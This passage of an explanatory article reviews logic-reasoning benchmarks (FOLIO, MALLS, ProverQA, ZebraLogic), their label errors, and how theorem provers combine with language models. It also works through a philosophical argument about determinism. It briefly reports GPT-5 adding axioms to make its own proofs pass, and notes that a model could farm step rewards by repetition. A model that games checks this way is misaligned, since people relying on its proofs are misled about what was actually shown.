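- Tom is not an Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's or Rio Grande wild turkey.
- Tom is a wild turkey.

The conclusion "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false. "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown, because the premises don't mention Joey.

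This is closer to ordinary English than "Each cat is a carnivore", but Schoelkopf and colleagues removed many of the features that make real arguments hard to check:

- **Competing readings.** They reworded ambiguous sentences where they could.
- **Unstated premises.** They added common-sense facts that a proof needed, such as that if one person is family to another, the second is also family to the first.
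- **Disputed premises.** They removed stories with strongly opinionated language and rewrote claims that were not well established. A claim about all science fiction, for example, became a claim about all science fiction "that Dan knows".
- **Possibility and time.** They left out the logics that deal with these, and their formulas ignore tense.

The texts are also short. FOLIO's sentences average about ten words, and its stories average about five premises. Before writing any formula, someone checking an essay has to find the premises and may have to decide what a vague word such as "fair" means. FOLIO doesn't require this work because its questions list the premises separately.

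None of these test sets measures whether a system detects a doubtful premise, because the task is to reason from the premises as given. PrOntoQA also has no questions whose answer is "neither", so it can't measure whether a system detects that the premises neither prove nor disprove a conclusion.

### An audit of FOLIO and MALLS

A translation test compares a model's formula with a reference formula, so the reference has to be right. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the references in two widely used collections. MALLS contains about 28,000 sentence-formula pairs written by GPT-4. Its makers set aside 1,000 of them as a test set and said that people had checked those pairs.

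Two reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow who had both taken logic courses, examined all of FOLIO's validation questions and the first 100 pairs in the MALLS test set. Each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. On FOLIO, they disagreed about whether a formula was correct for 9.1% of the items and about whether a sentence was ambiguous for 10.2%. On MALLS, these rates were 7% and 13%. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

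The study also included a control set of 213 formulas that students had written for logic textbook exercises and that an automatic marking tool had accepted.

| | FOLIO | MALLS | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% | 0% |
| Malformed | 10.5% | 3% | 0% |
| Well formed, but with the wrong meaning | 32.0% | 39% | 0% |
| Ambiguous English | 17.8% | 51% | 8.5% |

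One formula in MALLS mistranslates the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The formula means that every relaxing vacation has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, which reverses the "if".

Olausson and colleagues had already noticed that FOLIO translates "either … or" inconsistently. By FOLIO's own rules, the phrase means that exactly one option holds. But the formula for "an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" was ∀x (Rabbit(x) ∨ Squirrel(x)), which allowed both. It also omitted "animal", so it meant that everything is a rabbit or a squirrel.

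The 42.5% figure is the share of wrong items, not wrong sentences. The 275 FOLIO items consist of 202 conclusions and 73 stories, and a story counts as wrong if any of its roughly six sentences has a wrong formula. Brunello and colleagues estimate that the items contain about 640 sentences. If every wrong item had one wrong sentence, 18% of the sentences would be wrong. The true share is probably higher, since some stories contain several errors. In a story about a school club, for example, the formulas misspell both "Student" and a member's name, leave out a parenthesis and omit part of a condition.

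Overly strict reviewing seems unlikely to explain most of the errors. The reviewers didn't count unusual but consistent choices as errors, such as treating "school events" as the name of a single thing. If they had disagreed about 25 FOLIO items (9.1%) and all 25 were really correct, a third of the items would still have wrong formulas. The control set gives some further reassurance, but the reviewers chose it because its formulas had already passed a check, and its sentences come from textbook exercises. They may also have looked harder for errors in the other two sets.

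The ambiguity figures depend more on judgement. The reviewers called a sentence ambiguous if they could defend two non-equivalent formulas for it. "Some pets are not mammals" counts because "some" might mean at least one or at least two, a difference that seldom affects an argument. Ambiguity matters more in other cases, such as a sentence stating that an organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission and meets two other conditions. The sentence may be a definition, or it may only list conditions that are enough to make an organization non-profit. A reader can infer that a particular non-profit has a charitable mission only if the sentence is a definition.

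### What wrong formulas do to translation scores

Brunello and colleagues had three models translate the sentences. They tested whether each formula was equivalent to the reference, first using the original references and then their corrected versions.

| Accuracy on FOLIO | Original | Corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 11.0 |
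| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 13.1 |

The three models seem about equally good when scored against the original references, but Gemma leads by almost 13 points with the corrected ones. The wrong references had hidden most of its advantage, since a correct translation gets no credit when the reference is wrong. On MALLS, the gains were between 16 and 20 points.

Fairer marking against better references accounts for only part of the gain. The models also received a list of predicates and names to use, and the corrected version of the test came with a corrected list, which gave them better material to work with.

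Ambiguity lowers scores too. On the FOLIO items that the reviewers considered unambiguous, Gemma scored 82.7% with the corrected references. On the unambiguous MALLS items, it scored 93.9%.

### Wrong labels are a separate problem

Wrong formulas distort translation scores, but they don't directly affect the accuracy figures for Logic-LM or LINC. Researchers compare only these systems' final answers with the official labels ("true", "false" or "unknown"), so the figures are wrong only if some labels are wrong.

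Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on FOLIO's original formulas and got a different answer from the label 18% of the time. Most of these mismatches came from errors in the formulas. After reviewing the English as well, they changed the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions (8.4%).

Other researchers report different counts, partly because FOLIO exists in several versions. Schoelkopf and colleagues list 203 validation questions, and Olausson and colleagues found 204 in the version they used for LINC. They removed 22 of these:

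- In 4, a formula had unbalanced parentheses.
- In 8, the label contradicted the formulas, which they confirmed with Prover9 and by hand.
- In 10, the number of formulas did not match the number of premises.

At least 38 of the 204 questions (19%) had some kind of problem, including the 16 ambiguous or faulty ones that both LINC and chain of thought got wrong. The total may be higher, because the researchers didn't look for ambiguity in the questions that either method answered correctly.

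These errors are surprising, because Schoelkopf and colleagues had used an inference engine to check the formulas' syntax and whether they agreed with the labels. They also report that people trained in logic gave the official answer about 96% of the time on FOLIO's separate test questions. If 8.4% of those labels were wrong, people who reasoned correctly would have scored no more than about 92%. The test questions may have fewer errors, or the experts may sometimes have made the same mistakes as the writers. The 8.4% figure is also imprecise, because 17 errors in 202 questions are consistent with an underlying rate from about 5% to 13%.

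Wrong labels can also cause errors in a system that relies on them, such as Zheng and colleagues' MATP. If a label is wrong, MATP rejects a correct translation and may accept a faulty one that happens to match the label.

### Two systems three points apart

Researchers often claim an improvement of a few percentage points. Suppose two systems answer 80% and 77% of 200 questions correctly, but 8% of the labels are wrong. If the label errors are random, each system loses credit for 8% of its right answers. It also gains a little credit because its wrong answers sometimes match wrong labels. If each question has two possible wrong answers, this happens for about half of the wrong answers to mislabelled questions.

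- First system: 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 74.4%
- Second system: 0.77 × 0.92 + 0.23 × 0.04 = 71.8%

Random errors reduce the difference only from 3 points to 2.6, so they have little effect on the comparison. They affect the scores themselves more, since even a perfect system would get only 92%.

Errors that favour one system are more serious. A lead of three percentage points is only 6 questions, and 16 labels are wrong. Suppose the better system answers one of these 16 questions correctly and the other system gives the official answer, which is wrong. The better system is marked wrong and the other is marked right, so the lead shrinks by two questions. Three such errors would eliminate the lead, and four would reverse it.

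The official answers can favour one method over another. Brunello and colleagues found that in about 2% of cases the official answer depended on background knowledge that the text didn't state. In these cases, a system that uses a prover will tend to answer "unknown", which is strictly correct, and get no credit. A model that reasons in English may fill in the missing knowledge without mentioning it and give the official answer.

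Even with perfect labels, a three-point gap on 200 questions could easily be due to chance. In the LINC experiment with GPT-4, one method was right and the other wrong on 29% of the questions. At that rate, a three-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 1,200 questions. A larger test set would reduce this random variation but would not remove a bias in the labels.

### What ProverQA improves

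Qi and colleagues built ProverQA to avoid some of these problems. It has 1,500 questions in three equal groups, with proofs of 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 9 steps.

For each question, a language model writes a background story about a named person or pet. A program then builds the logic backwards from the conclusion. It might start with "Sawyer is a successful dancer", choose a rule with that conclusion, and use Prover9 to work out which other facts have to be true. It repeats this until the proof is long enough. The language model then turns the formulas into English that fits the story, such as a rule that if Sawyer has good dance skills and charisma, he is a successful dancer. The program also adds irrelevant facts and shuffles the premises.

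This method has two advantages. The labels are calculated from the formulas, so the two should not disagree, as they sometimes do in FOLIO. Researchers can also generate new questions whenever they suspect that the old ones were in a model's training data. FOLIO's questions are fixed, and many concern real facts, so a model may be able to answer them from its training data without reasoning from the premises.

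All the 2024 models that Qi and colleagues tested struggled with the hardest third of ProverQA. Using chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 100% on PrOntoQA and 72% on FOLIO, but 50% on these questions. That score rose to 62% when the researchers removed the irrelevant facts and put the premises in logical order.

But a label can be correct for the formulas and wrong for the English. If the language model writes "Sawyer is a poet or a musician" for a formula that rules out being both, a reader who takes "or" to allow both may reach a different answer than Prover9 did. FOLIO's writers translated English into logic, and ProverQA's model translates logic into English, and either step can change the meaning. ProverQA's questions also still list their premises.

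Researchers can narrow the test further by using only part of it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) dropped every ProverQA question whose answer was "uncertain" and kept 64 test questions at each level of difficulty. A score of 80% on 64 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Without the "uncertain" questions, the test can't measure how often a system claims to have settled a question that the premises leave open.

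## Do provers still help now that models reason better on their own?

On FOLIO, GPT-4 did about as well with chain of thought as with LINC. One view is that a solver's advantage disappears as models improve, because a better model makes fewer mistakes in its own reasoning, while a translation into logic can still leave out part of the text. The opposing view is that the advantage remains when a problem needs a long search or when someone wants a proof as well as an answer.

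Both views can be right, because a solver can offer four separate benefits:

- more right answers
- fewer confident errors, in which the system answers "true" or "false" and is wrong
- lower cost
- a proof that someone else can check

An accuracy figure measures only the first of these.

### Puzzles and science facts

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared chain of thought with programs that a model writes for a solver. Their main puzzle set, ZebraLogic, has 1,000 "zebra puzzles", in which clues determine who lives in each of a row of houses and what each person eats, likes or owns. Here is a small one with three houses, adapted from their prompt:

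- Eric eats spaghetti and likes yellow.
- Peter lives directly to the left of Eric.
- The person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow.
- The person who eats pizza lives next to the person who likes red.

Eric has a neighbour on his left, so he lives in house 2 or 3. Suppose he lives in house 2. Then the person who likes red lives at one end of the row, and the pizza eater must live in house 2. But Eric lives there and eats spaghetti, so we have to undo the guess and put him in house 3, which works.

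Three people can be assigned to three houses in 6 ways, as can three lunches and three colours, so this puzzle has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements. A puzzle with six houses and six properties has about 10¹⁷. A solver tries values and undoes failed guesses automatically. He and Wang observed that a model using chain of thought tends to deduce forwards instead, and makes more mistakes as the puzzles grow.

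The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy. GSM-Hard contains school arithmetic problems with some numbers replaced by much larger ones. EntailmentBank problems require a series of steps from known facts, mostly about science, to a hypothesis.

| GPT-4o | ZebraLogic | GSM-Hard | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 28.2% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| Prolog, no worked example | 28.9% | 71.3% | 27.4% |
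| Prolog, one worked example | 58.8% | 78.0% | Not tested |
| Python, no worked example | 38.1% | 75.7% | Not tested |
| Python, one worked example | 71.7% | 72.6% | Not tested |

On ZebraLogic, the solver raised accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7%, but only when the prompt included a worked example. In the example, each sentence of a puzzle appeared in the program as a comment, with its translation directly underneath. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write programs that skipped steps.

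EntailmentBank poses the opposite difficulty, because the search is short but the translation has to include knowledge that readers take for granted. For example, He and Wang consider it hard to translate the sentence that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere falls when plants absorb it. The formulas have to connect an event with a change in a quantity, using the same terms as the hypothesis. A model that reasons in English can supply missing knowledge without stating it, but a solver stops at the first missing rule, as Bos's prover did with Tomba's medals.

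The 54-point gap on EntailmentBank probably overstates Prolog's disadvantage, though, because He and Wang tested Prolog there only without a worked example. On ZebraLogic, adding an example doubled Prolog's score.

The results by puzzle size also show that a solver can fail on large puzzles. GPT-4o's Prolog programs solved at least 65% of the puzzles at every size with up to 8 million possible arrangements, but none at sizes with more than 190 million. Translation errors are unlikely to cause such a sudden drop, so the programs probably ran out of time or memory. The Python programs' success rate fell more gradually, to 12.5% on the largest puzzles.

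He and Wang combined a solver with only two models, GPT-4o and CodeLlama 13B (a small model for writing code). Neither is a reasoning model, so their results can't settle whether provers still help current systems.

### Swapping the nouns

A model may get a question right because the question resembles its training text, then fail when the same problem uses unfamiliar words. A prover's result doesn't depend on what the predicates mean, so a system that uses one should be less affected by unfamiliar words. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann tested this in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), using 81 problems from FOLIO. Each problem had a second version with the same logic but implausible nouns. For example, "Every violin is an instrument" might become "Every violin is a vegetable".

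| Accuracy, original → swapped nouns | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% → 61.7% | 60.5% → 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 72.8% | 60.5% → 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% → 86.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% → 90.1% | 69.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% → 90.1% | 70.4% → 74.1% |

LINC's accuracy never changed by more than five points, while chain of thought lost about 20 points or more with two models. But with the other three, including the two largest, chain of thought was about as steady as LINC, and with every model it was more accurate than LINC, even after the swap. LINC was steady partly because it made many translation errors on both versions.

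Bansal and colleagues then had the models reason about each sentence before writing its formula. This raised LINC's accuracy on FOLIO's 204 validation questions by 1 to 10 points with all five models, but chain of thought still did better. These models are small and predate today's reasoning models.

### Reasoning models and bigger puzzles

Reasoning models removed much of the solver's advantage on ZebraLogic. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) gives leaderboard figures in which OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, solved 91.7% of the puzzles without a solver. GPT-4o with a solver scored 20 percentage points lower.

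Skaisgiris and colleagues' system still did better than o3-mini. In their system, a language model translates each clue into a call to a solver, which looks for every arrangement that fits. If there are none, the system prompts the model to loosen a constraint, and if there are several, to revise its reading of the clues. With Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the system solved 97.9% of the puzzles. As with SatLM, this feedback relies on each puzzle having exactly one solution.

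They also made 400 larger puzzles, called ZebraExtreme, with up to 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements. OpenAI's small open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of them with a solver and none without one. But every unaided attempt reached the output limit of 30,720 tokens (pieces of words) before giving an answer, so a higher limit might have changed the result.

ZebraLogic's limit of only 4,096 tokens seems to have distorted those results too. With the solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 34% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles but 94% of the smaller group in ZebraExtreme, although the ZebraExtreme puzzles are harder. The obvious explanation is that ZebraExtreme had a higher token limit.

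The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B solved 35.5% of ZebraLogic puzzles unaided, compared with 70.9% for the ordinary version. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may confuse the model. It seems more likely that the model reached its token limit, since it solved 92% of the smallest puzzles and none in the two groups with the largest puzzles.

### Newer models on FOLIO and ProverQA

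*Prove What You Can* compares several methods on questions closer to ordinary arguments, using five newer models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The table shows average accuracy. The ProverQA questions come from the hardest third of that benchmark.

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% |
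| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% |

LINC, which translates the whole problem at once, did slightly worse than chain of thought on FOLIO. On ProofWriter it did clearly better on average, but not with every model. GPT-5 Nano scored 96.0% on ProofWriter with chain of thought and 97.3% with LINC, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 scored 26 points lower with chain of thought than with LINC. These results fit the view that the solver helps better models less.

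Hybrid Reasoning, the method that *Prove What You Can* introduces, uses the prover more selectively:

1. The model writes a series of steps, names the premises or earlier steps that support each one, and gives a verdict.
2. The system translates each step separately, and Prover9 tests whether the step follows from its stated support.
3. If the model's verdict is "true" or "false", the system keeps it.
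4. If the verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the claim or its negation from the premises and the steps that passed.

This helps because the models often stopped too early, even though about 93% of their steps passed the test. On ProverQA, they answered "uncertain" to 47% of the questions that the premises settle. Across all the test sets, Prover9 changed 378 "uncertain" verdicts, and 326 of the new verdicts were right.

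The gain was smaller for models that did well alone. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest unaided score on ProverQA and tied for the highest on FOLIO. Hybrid Reasoning improved on Qwen's best unaided score by 3.3 points on FOLIO (six questions) and 2.4 points on ProverQA (five questions). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 12.1 points on FOLIO and 19.1 on ProverQA. FOLIO's remaining label errors also make small differences between high scores hard to interpret.

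The comparison may overstate what the prover itself adds. Hybrid Reasoning makes a second attempt at questions the model left open, while the unaided models got only one. The prompts for the unaided models also asked for either a short chain of thought or just the answer, so these models may do better when they reason at length. Four of the five models are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions.

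Neither of the two comparisons from 2026 tests a leading reasoning model with and without a solver while giving it ample room to think. We therefore don't yet know how many more questions the best current models would answer correctly with a solver.

### Confident errors, cost and proofs

In 2023, LINC made GPT-4 more cautious, with fewer wrong "true" and "false" verdicts. Hybrid Reasoning instead increased both right answers and confident errors. The share of false claims that its models called true rose from 2.7% before the prover step to 6.0% after it.

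Most of these errors seem avoidable. Prover9 introduced 52 wrong verdicts, and 41 of them came from formulas that contradicted each other. A consistency check like Faithful-Refiner's is designed to catch such contradictions.

The prover did little to correct the models' confident errors. When *Prove What You Can* also let it overrule "true" and "false" verdicts, it changed only 10 to 15 of 2,500 and introduced more errors than it corrected.

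A solver can save money when unaided reasoning would be long. With a solver, Devstral Small 2 reached 97.9% on ZebraLogic even without the feedback loop, so one call to a fairly small model was usually enough. On ZebraExtreme, gpt-oss-20b reasoning unaided used its whole allowance without producing an answer. But checking an answer can cost more than producing it. Outside PrOntoQA, Hybrid Reasoning produced an average of 4.4 steps per question, and each step needed its own translation and prover run.

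**Proofs.** Hybrid Reasoning is more accurate than LINC on FOLIO, but it doesn't prove all of its verdicts. It provides a proof for each step that passes and for each verdict that Prover9 supplies, but not for the "true" and "false" verdicts it takes from the model. With LINC, every "true" or "false" verdict is backed by a proof from its formulas.

Even without a full proof, the share of steps that pass helps predict whether a model's verdict is right. On ProofWriter, the models' own verdicts were right 91% of the time when every step passed and 66% when only some did. On ProverQA, the figures were 65% and 57%. The signal was much weaker there because a series of valid steps can still stop short of the conclusion.

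This benefit remains even when the model is good at logic. If a model is right 98% of the time, a reader still can't tell whether a particular argument is among the 2% that are wrong. Better models can also make proofs easier to get. GPT-5 wrote its own formulas and Lean proofs, though it sometimes added axioms to make the proofs work.

### Using the solver as a teacher

A solver can also help during training, so that the model later reasons better without one. The survey by Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describes an early example, LoGiPT, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of logic solvers.

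Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, use Z3 to judge a model's steps during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and receives a score for each attempt. Their method, SPRING, has the model write the clues as formulas, then a series of steps in both English and logic, and finally the solution. It rewards steps that are valid and also add something new. Suppose three people live in three houses, Ann lives in house 1, and Ben lives directly to her right. Z3 would classify possible steps like this:

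| Step | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Ben lives in house 2 | Valid and new |
| Ben does not live in house 3 | Valid, but already follows from the step above |
| Nobody lives in two houses | True of every such puzzle, so no progress |
| Cara lives in house 2 | Contradicts the clues |

Without the requirement that steps be new, a model could collect rewards by repeating itself. A right answer still counts for more than good steps. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a right answer with ideal steps earns 1.55 points, a right answer without any of the solver's rewards earns 0.85, and a wrong answer with ideal steps earns 0.60.

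The fairest comparison is with the same model trained only on whether its answers were right. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, using the better of two prompts for each baseline:

| Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| Trained with SPRING | 77.9% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on answers. The solver's judgements added about seven points on each set and also seem to have improved the reasoning itself. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, successful solutions to ZebraLogic puzzles averaged 22 steps, compared with 35 when Ali and colleagues left out the reward for new steps. In failed attempts, contradictions fell from 6.8 per 100 steps to 0.5.

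However, Z3 checks the steps against the model's own formulas for the clues, so a wrong step can count as valid if the model mistranslates a clue. The reward for right answers discourages this. The models were also tested on the same kinds of puzzle they trained on, so the results are weak evidence that they would argue better in prose.

*SAT-RL* (2026) trains a model to use a solver and rewards it for translating problems into formulas that are logically equivalent to the correct ones. On puzzles like those in its training, Qwen3.5-9B answered 97.2% correctly, and 94.0% of its translations were equivalent. When it was trained on answers alone, the figures were 91.2% and 80.6%, so it got the right answer from wrong formulas on at least a tenth of the puzzles.

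### Logical notation without a solver

A cheaper idea is to borrow the solver's notation and leave out the solver. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, number the premises and give the model worked examples in a fixed format. At each step, the model names the rule it is using, states what follows, and updates a list of known facts, labelled KB for "knowledge base". For the argument about Ann, it would write something like this:

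- Rule1: Whoever makes a promise is bound
- KB = {Ann made a promise}
- F(KB(Ann made a promise), Rule1) => Ann is bound
- KB = {Ann made a promise, Ann is bound}
- Validate(Ann is bound) = True

The list helps the model avoid repeating the same reasoning. Compared with ordinary chain of thought, the format raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 78.7% on ProofWriter and from 72.7% to 77.3% on LogicalDeduction. GPT-4 scored 77.1% on ProofWriter with the format, close to the 79.7% that Pan and colleagues reported for Logic-LM with its solver. LINC's Scratchpad test showed no such benefit, but there the model gave its verdict straight after writing the formulas, whereas here it uses the notation to organise its reasoning.

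On FOLIO, the format lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.0% to 65.2%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to outside knowledge. In a question about the tennis player Novak Djokovic, ordinary chain of thought added that he is famous and an athlete, which the premises don't state, while the new format kept the model to the listed premises. This restriction lowers accuracy when the official answer depends on common knowledge, but it is useful when a model is supposed to report what the premises alone support.

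The format doesn't guarantee that the model follows its own rules. The model can write "F(KB, Rule1)" before a conclusion that Rule1 doesn't support, and no program will reject the step. Because each step names its rule, the argument is easier to check by hand, but a reader still has to check it.

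## What can a prover show about an AI-written philosophical argument?

Unlike the questions in a test set, a philosophical argument has no official answer, and readers may disagree about its premises, the meaning of its main words and its conclusion. Here is an invented argument of a kind that a language model might write:

*No one is responsible for what they could not avoid. If determinism is true, no one could avoid anything they did. So if determinism is true, no one deserves blame.*

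Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. The formulas and proofs for this argument are a hand-worked illustration, not the output of any system.

### From prose to proof

In the formulas, x is a person and y is an act. Blame(x, y) means that x deserves blame for y, and the other predicates work the same way. Determinism has no variables because it is simply true or false.

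- First premise: ∀x ∀y (¬CouldAvoid(x, y) → ¬Responsible(x, y))
- Second premise: Determinism → ∀x ∀y (Did(x, y) → ¬CouldAvoid(x, y))
- Conclusion: Determinism → ∀x ∀y (Did(x, y) → ¬Blame(x, y))

The conclusion does not follow. In one countermodel, determinism is true and Ann told a lie that she could not avoid telling. She is not responsible for the lie, but she deserves blame for it. Both premises are true here and the conclusion is false.

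Most readers would object that nobody deserves blame for something they are not responsible for. That is the bridging premise the argument left out:

- Bridging premise: ∀x ∀y (Blame(x, y) → Responsible(x, y))

The proof succeeds with this premise. Suppose the conclusion is false. Then determinism is true, and some person a did some act b and deserves blame for it.

1. Determinism (the conclusion, negated)
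2. Did(a, b) (the conclusion, negated)
3. Blame(a, b) (the conclusion, negated)
4. Responsible(a, b) (from 3 and the bridging premise)
5. CouldAvoid(a, b) (from 4 and the first premise)
6. ¬CouldAvoid(a, b) (from 1, 2 and the second premise)
7. Contradiction (from 5 and 6)

The proof also depends on reading "no one deserves blame" as "no one deserves blame for anything they did". Without Did in the conclusion, the argument fails again. For example, Ann might deserve blame for failing to call an ambulance, and if a failure to act isn't something she did, the second premise doesn't apply to it.

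### Two senses of "could avoid"

The translation uses the same predicate, CouldAvoid, in both premises, but "Ann could have avoided lying" has at least two meanings. It can mean that she would have told the truth if she had chosen to (AvoidIfChosen), or that she could have told the truth even with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were (AvoidSamePast).

The first premise is easier to accept with AvoidIfChosen, because we often excuse people whose choices would have made no difference. The second is easier to accept with AvoidSamePast, because determinism leaves only one possible future for a given past. If each premise has its more plausible sense, the formulas are:

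- First premise: ∀x ∀y (¬AvoidIfChosen(x, y) → ¬Responsible(x, y))
- Second premise: Determinism → ∀x ∀y (Did(x, y) → ¬AvoidSamePast(x, y))

The conclusion no longer follows, even with the bridging premise. In a countermodel, determinism is true and the past made Ann's lie inevitable, but she would have told the truth if she had chosen to, and she is responsible and blameworthy for the lie. This is roughly the view of compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their acts even if determinism is true.

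| Sense in the first premise | Sense in the second premise | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvoidIfChosen | AvoidIfChosen | Proved | The second premise looks false, since a different choice could have led to a different act |
| AvoidSamePast | AvoidSamePast | Proved | Compatibilists reject the first premise |
| AvoidIfChosen | AvoidSamePast | Neither | The conclusion does not follow |

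The English is the same in all three rows, so the verdict depends on the translator's choice of predicates. A model will probably use a single predicate, as systems like MATP encourage. Using one predicate usually prevents errors, but here it would hide the argument's main flaw.

A repair loop could also make the mixed version valid by adding the premise that anyone who could avoid an act in the first sense could also avoid it in the second. The prover would accept the result, although the new premise conflicts with the distinction that compatibilists rely on.

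### Idle and inconsistent premises

Suppose the essay also states that determinism is true. The proof doesn't use this claim, because the conclusion is about what follows *if* determinism is true. The claim would therefore be missing from a list of the axioms the proof uses. A proof would need the claim if the essay went on to conclude that nobody deserves blame for anything they have done.

Now suppose the essay ends by declaring that judges are responsible for the harsh sentences they have passed. With CouldAvoid in both premises, four of the essay's claims are inconsistent:

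- No one is responsible for what they could not avoid.
- If determinism is true, no one could avoid anything they did.
- Determinism is true.
- Some judges are responsible for sentences they have passed.

A consistency check would detect this, which is useful in a long essay whose conflicting claims may be pages apart. But the check can't determine which claim to give up. Without the third claim, the others entail that determinism is false. So the two original premises can support a case against blame or against determinism, depending on what the reader is more confident about.

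### Truth, fair readings and the right question

A prover can check an argument for a premise, but it can't determine whether the premise is true. Someone might defend the second premise by arguing that nobody has control over the past or the laws of nature, and so nobody has control over what the two together determine. This argument needs the principle that if people have no control over something, they have no control over its consequences. Philosophers dispute that principle too, so checking the argument only moves the disagreement from the premise to the principle.

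A prover also cannot show whether a reading is fair to the writer. A hostile translator could use two predicates for "could avoid" and reject the argument, while a friendly one could use a single predicate and accept it. The prover's verdict would be correct in both cases. What the writer meant depends on the rest of the essay, and the writer may not have noticed that the phrase has two senses.

The arrow in the formulas raises a less obvious problem. In first-order logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A philosopher might think that determinism is false but that people would still deserve blame if it were true. She would reject the English conclusion but would have to accept its formula, which is true if determinism is false. The formula is therefore too weak to express what she and the writer disagree about.

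Modal logic, which deals with possibility and necessity, can express the stronger claim that no one deserves blame in any possible situation where determinism is true. Proving this claim requires stronger premises too, because nothing follows about other possible situations if the first premise and the bridging premise hold only in the actual world.

Finally, a valid argument can answer a badly chosen question. Blame(x, y) is either true or false, but people usually think blame comes in degrees. A court that wants to know how much a difficult childhood should reduce a sentence would get little help from a proof about whether anyone deserves any blame.

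### Repairing ethical explanations

Experiments on moral reasoning have used much simpler material. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tested a repair loop on 311 short statements about morally unacceptable acts, such as "I crushed the frog". The task was to identify which norm each act violated, such as care, fairness or authority, and to explain why.

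Logic-Explainer uses GPT-3.5 to write an explanation, name a norm, and translate the explanation into rules in Prolog, a logic-programming language. A solver works backwards from each possible violation and looks for facts that would establish it. If the solver arrives at the norm GPT-3.5 named, the system counts the explanation as valid. Otherwise, the system keeps only the facts that appeared in a proof, and GPT-3.5 adds missing premises and reconsiders its choice of norm.

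The table shows the share of valid explanations and the macro F1 score for identifying the violated norms.

| | Easier statements | Harder statements |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% |
| Valid, Logic-Explainer before repair | 40.4% | 31.7% |
| Valid, Logic-Explainer after three rounds | 65.1% | 55.2% |
| Norm score, chain of thought | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Norm score, Logic-Explainer before repair | 52.8 | 58.3 |
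| Norm score, Logic-Explainer after three rounds | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Norm score, people | 85.1 | 83.4 |

On the harder statements, repair raised the share of valid explanations by more than 23 percentage points but the norm score by only 0.3. The model's moral classifications hardly improved, although its explanations supported them much more often. An explanation can count as valid even if the norm is wrong, because the solver only has to reach the same answer as the model.

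The loop was good at removing unnecessary premises. Among the valid explanations of the easier statements, the share containing one fell from 86.6% to 4.6%. Quan and colleagues also examined a sample of the explanations that were still invalid and found that about 82% lacked a plausible premise and could have been repaired by adding it.

"Valid" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere in this subject, because the solver can treat two predicates as the same if their words are similar enough. For the frog, the model wrote that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. The system had a rule that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care, but none that a pushing force is physical harm. The solver completed the proof because it gave the two phrases a similarity score of 0.823, above its threshold of 0.5.

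This tolerance helps when a model uses two words for one idea, but it can also let the prover complete a bad argument. If the model described a hug as compression, the prover would use the same steps to conclude that hugging a dog violates the norm of care. A strict prover would fail at the step from a pushing force to physical harm.

All the statements in the experiment described acts already labelled unacceptable, so it did not test whether the system could decide if an act was wrong. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't reason precisely about moral dilemmas, and that people from different cultures may interpret the same statement differently.

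### Training a model on Navya-Nyaya

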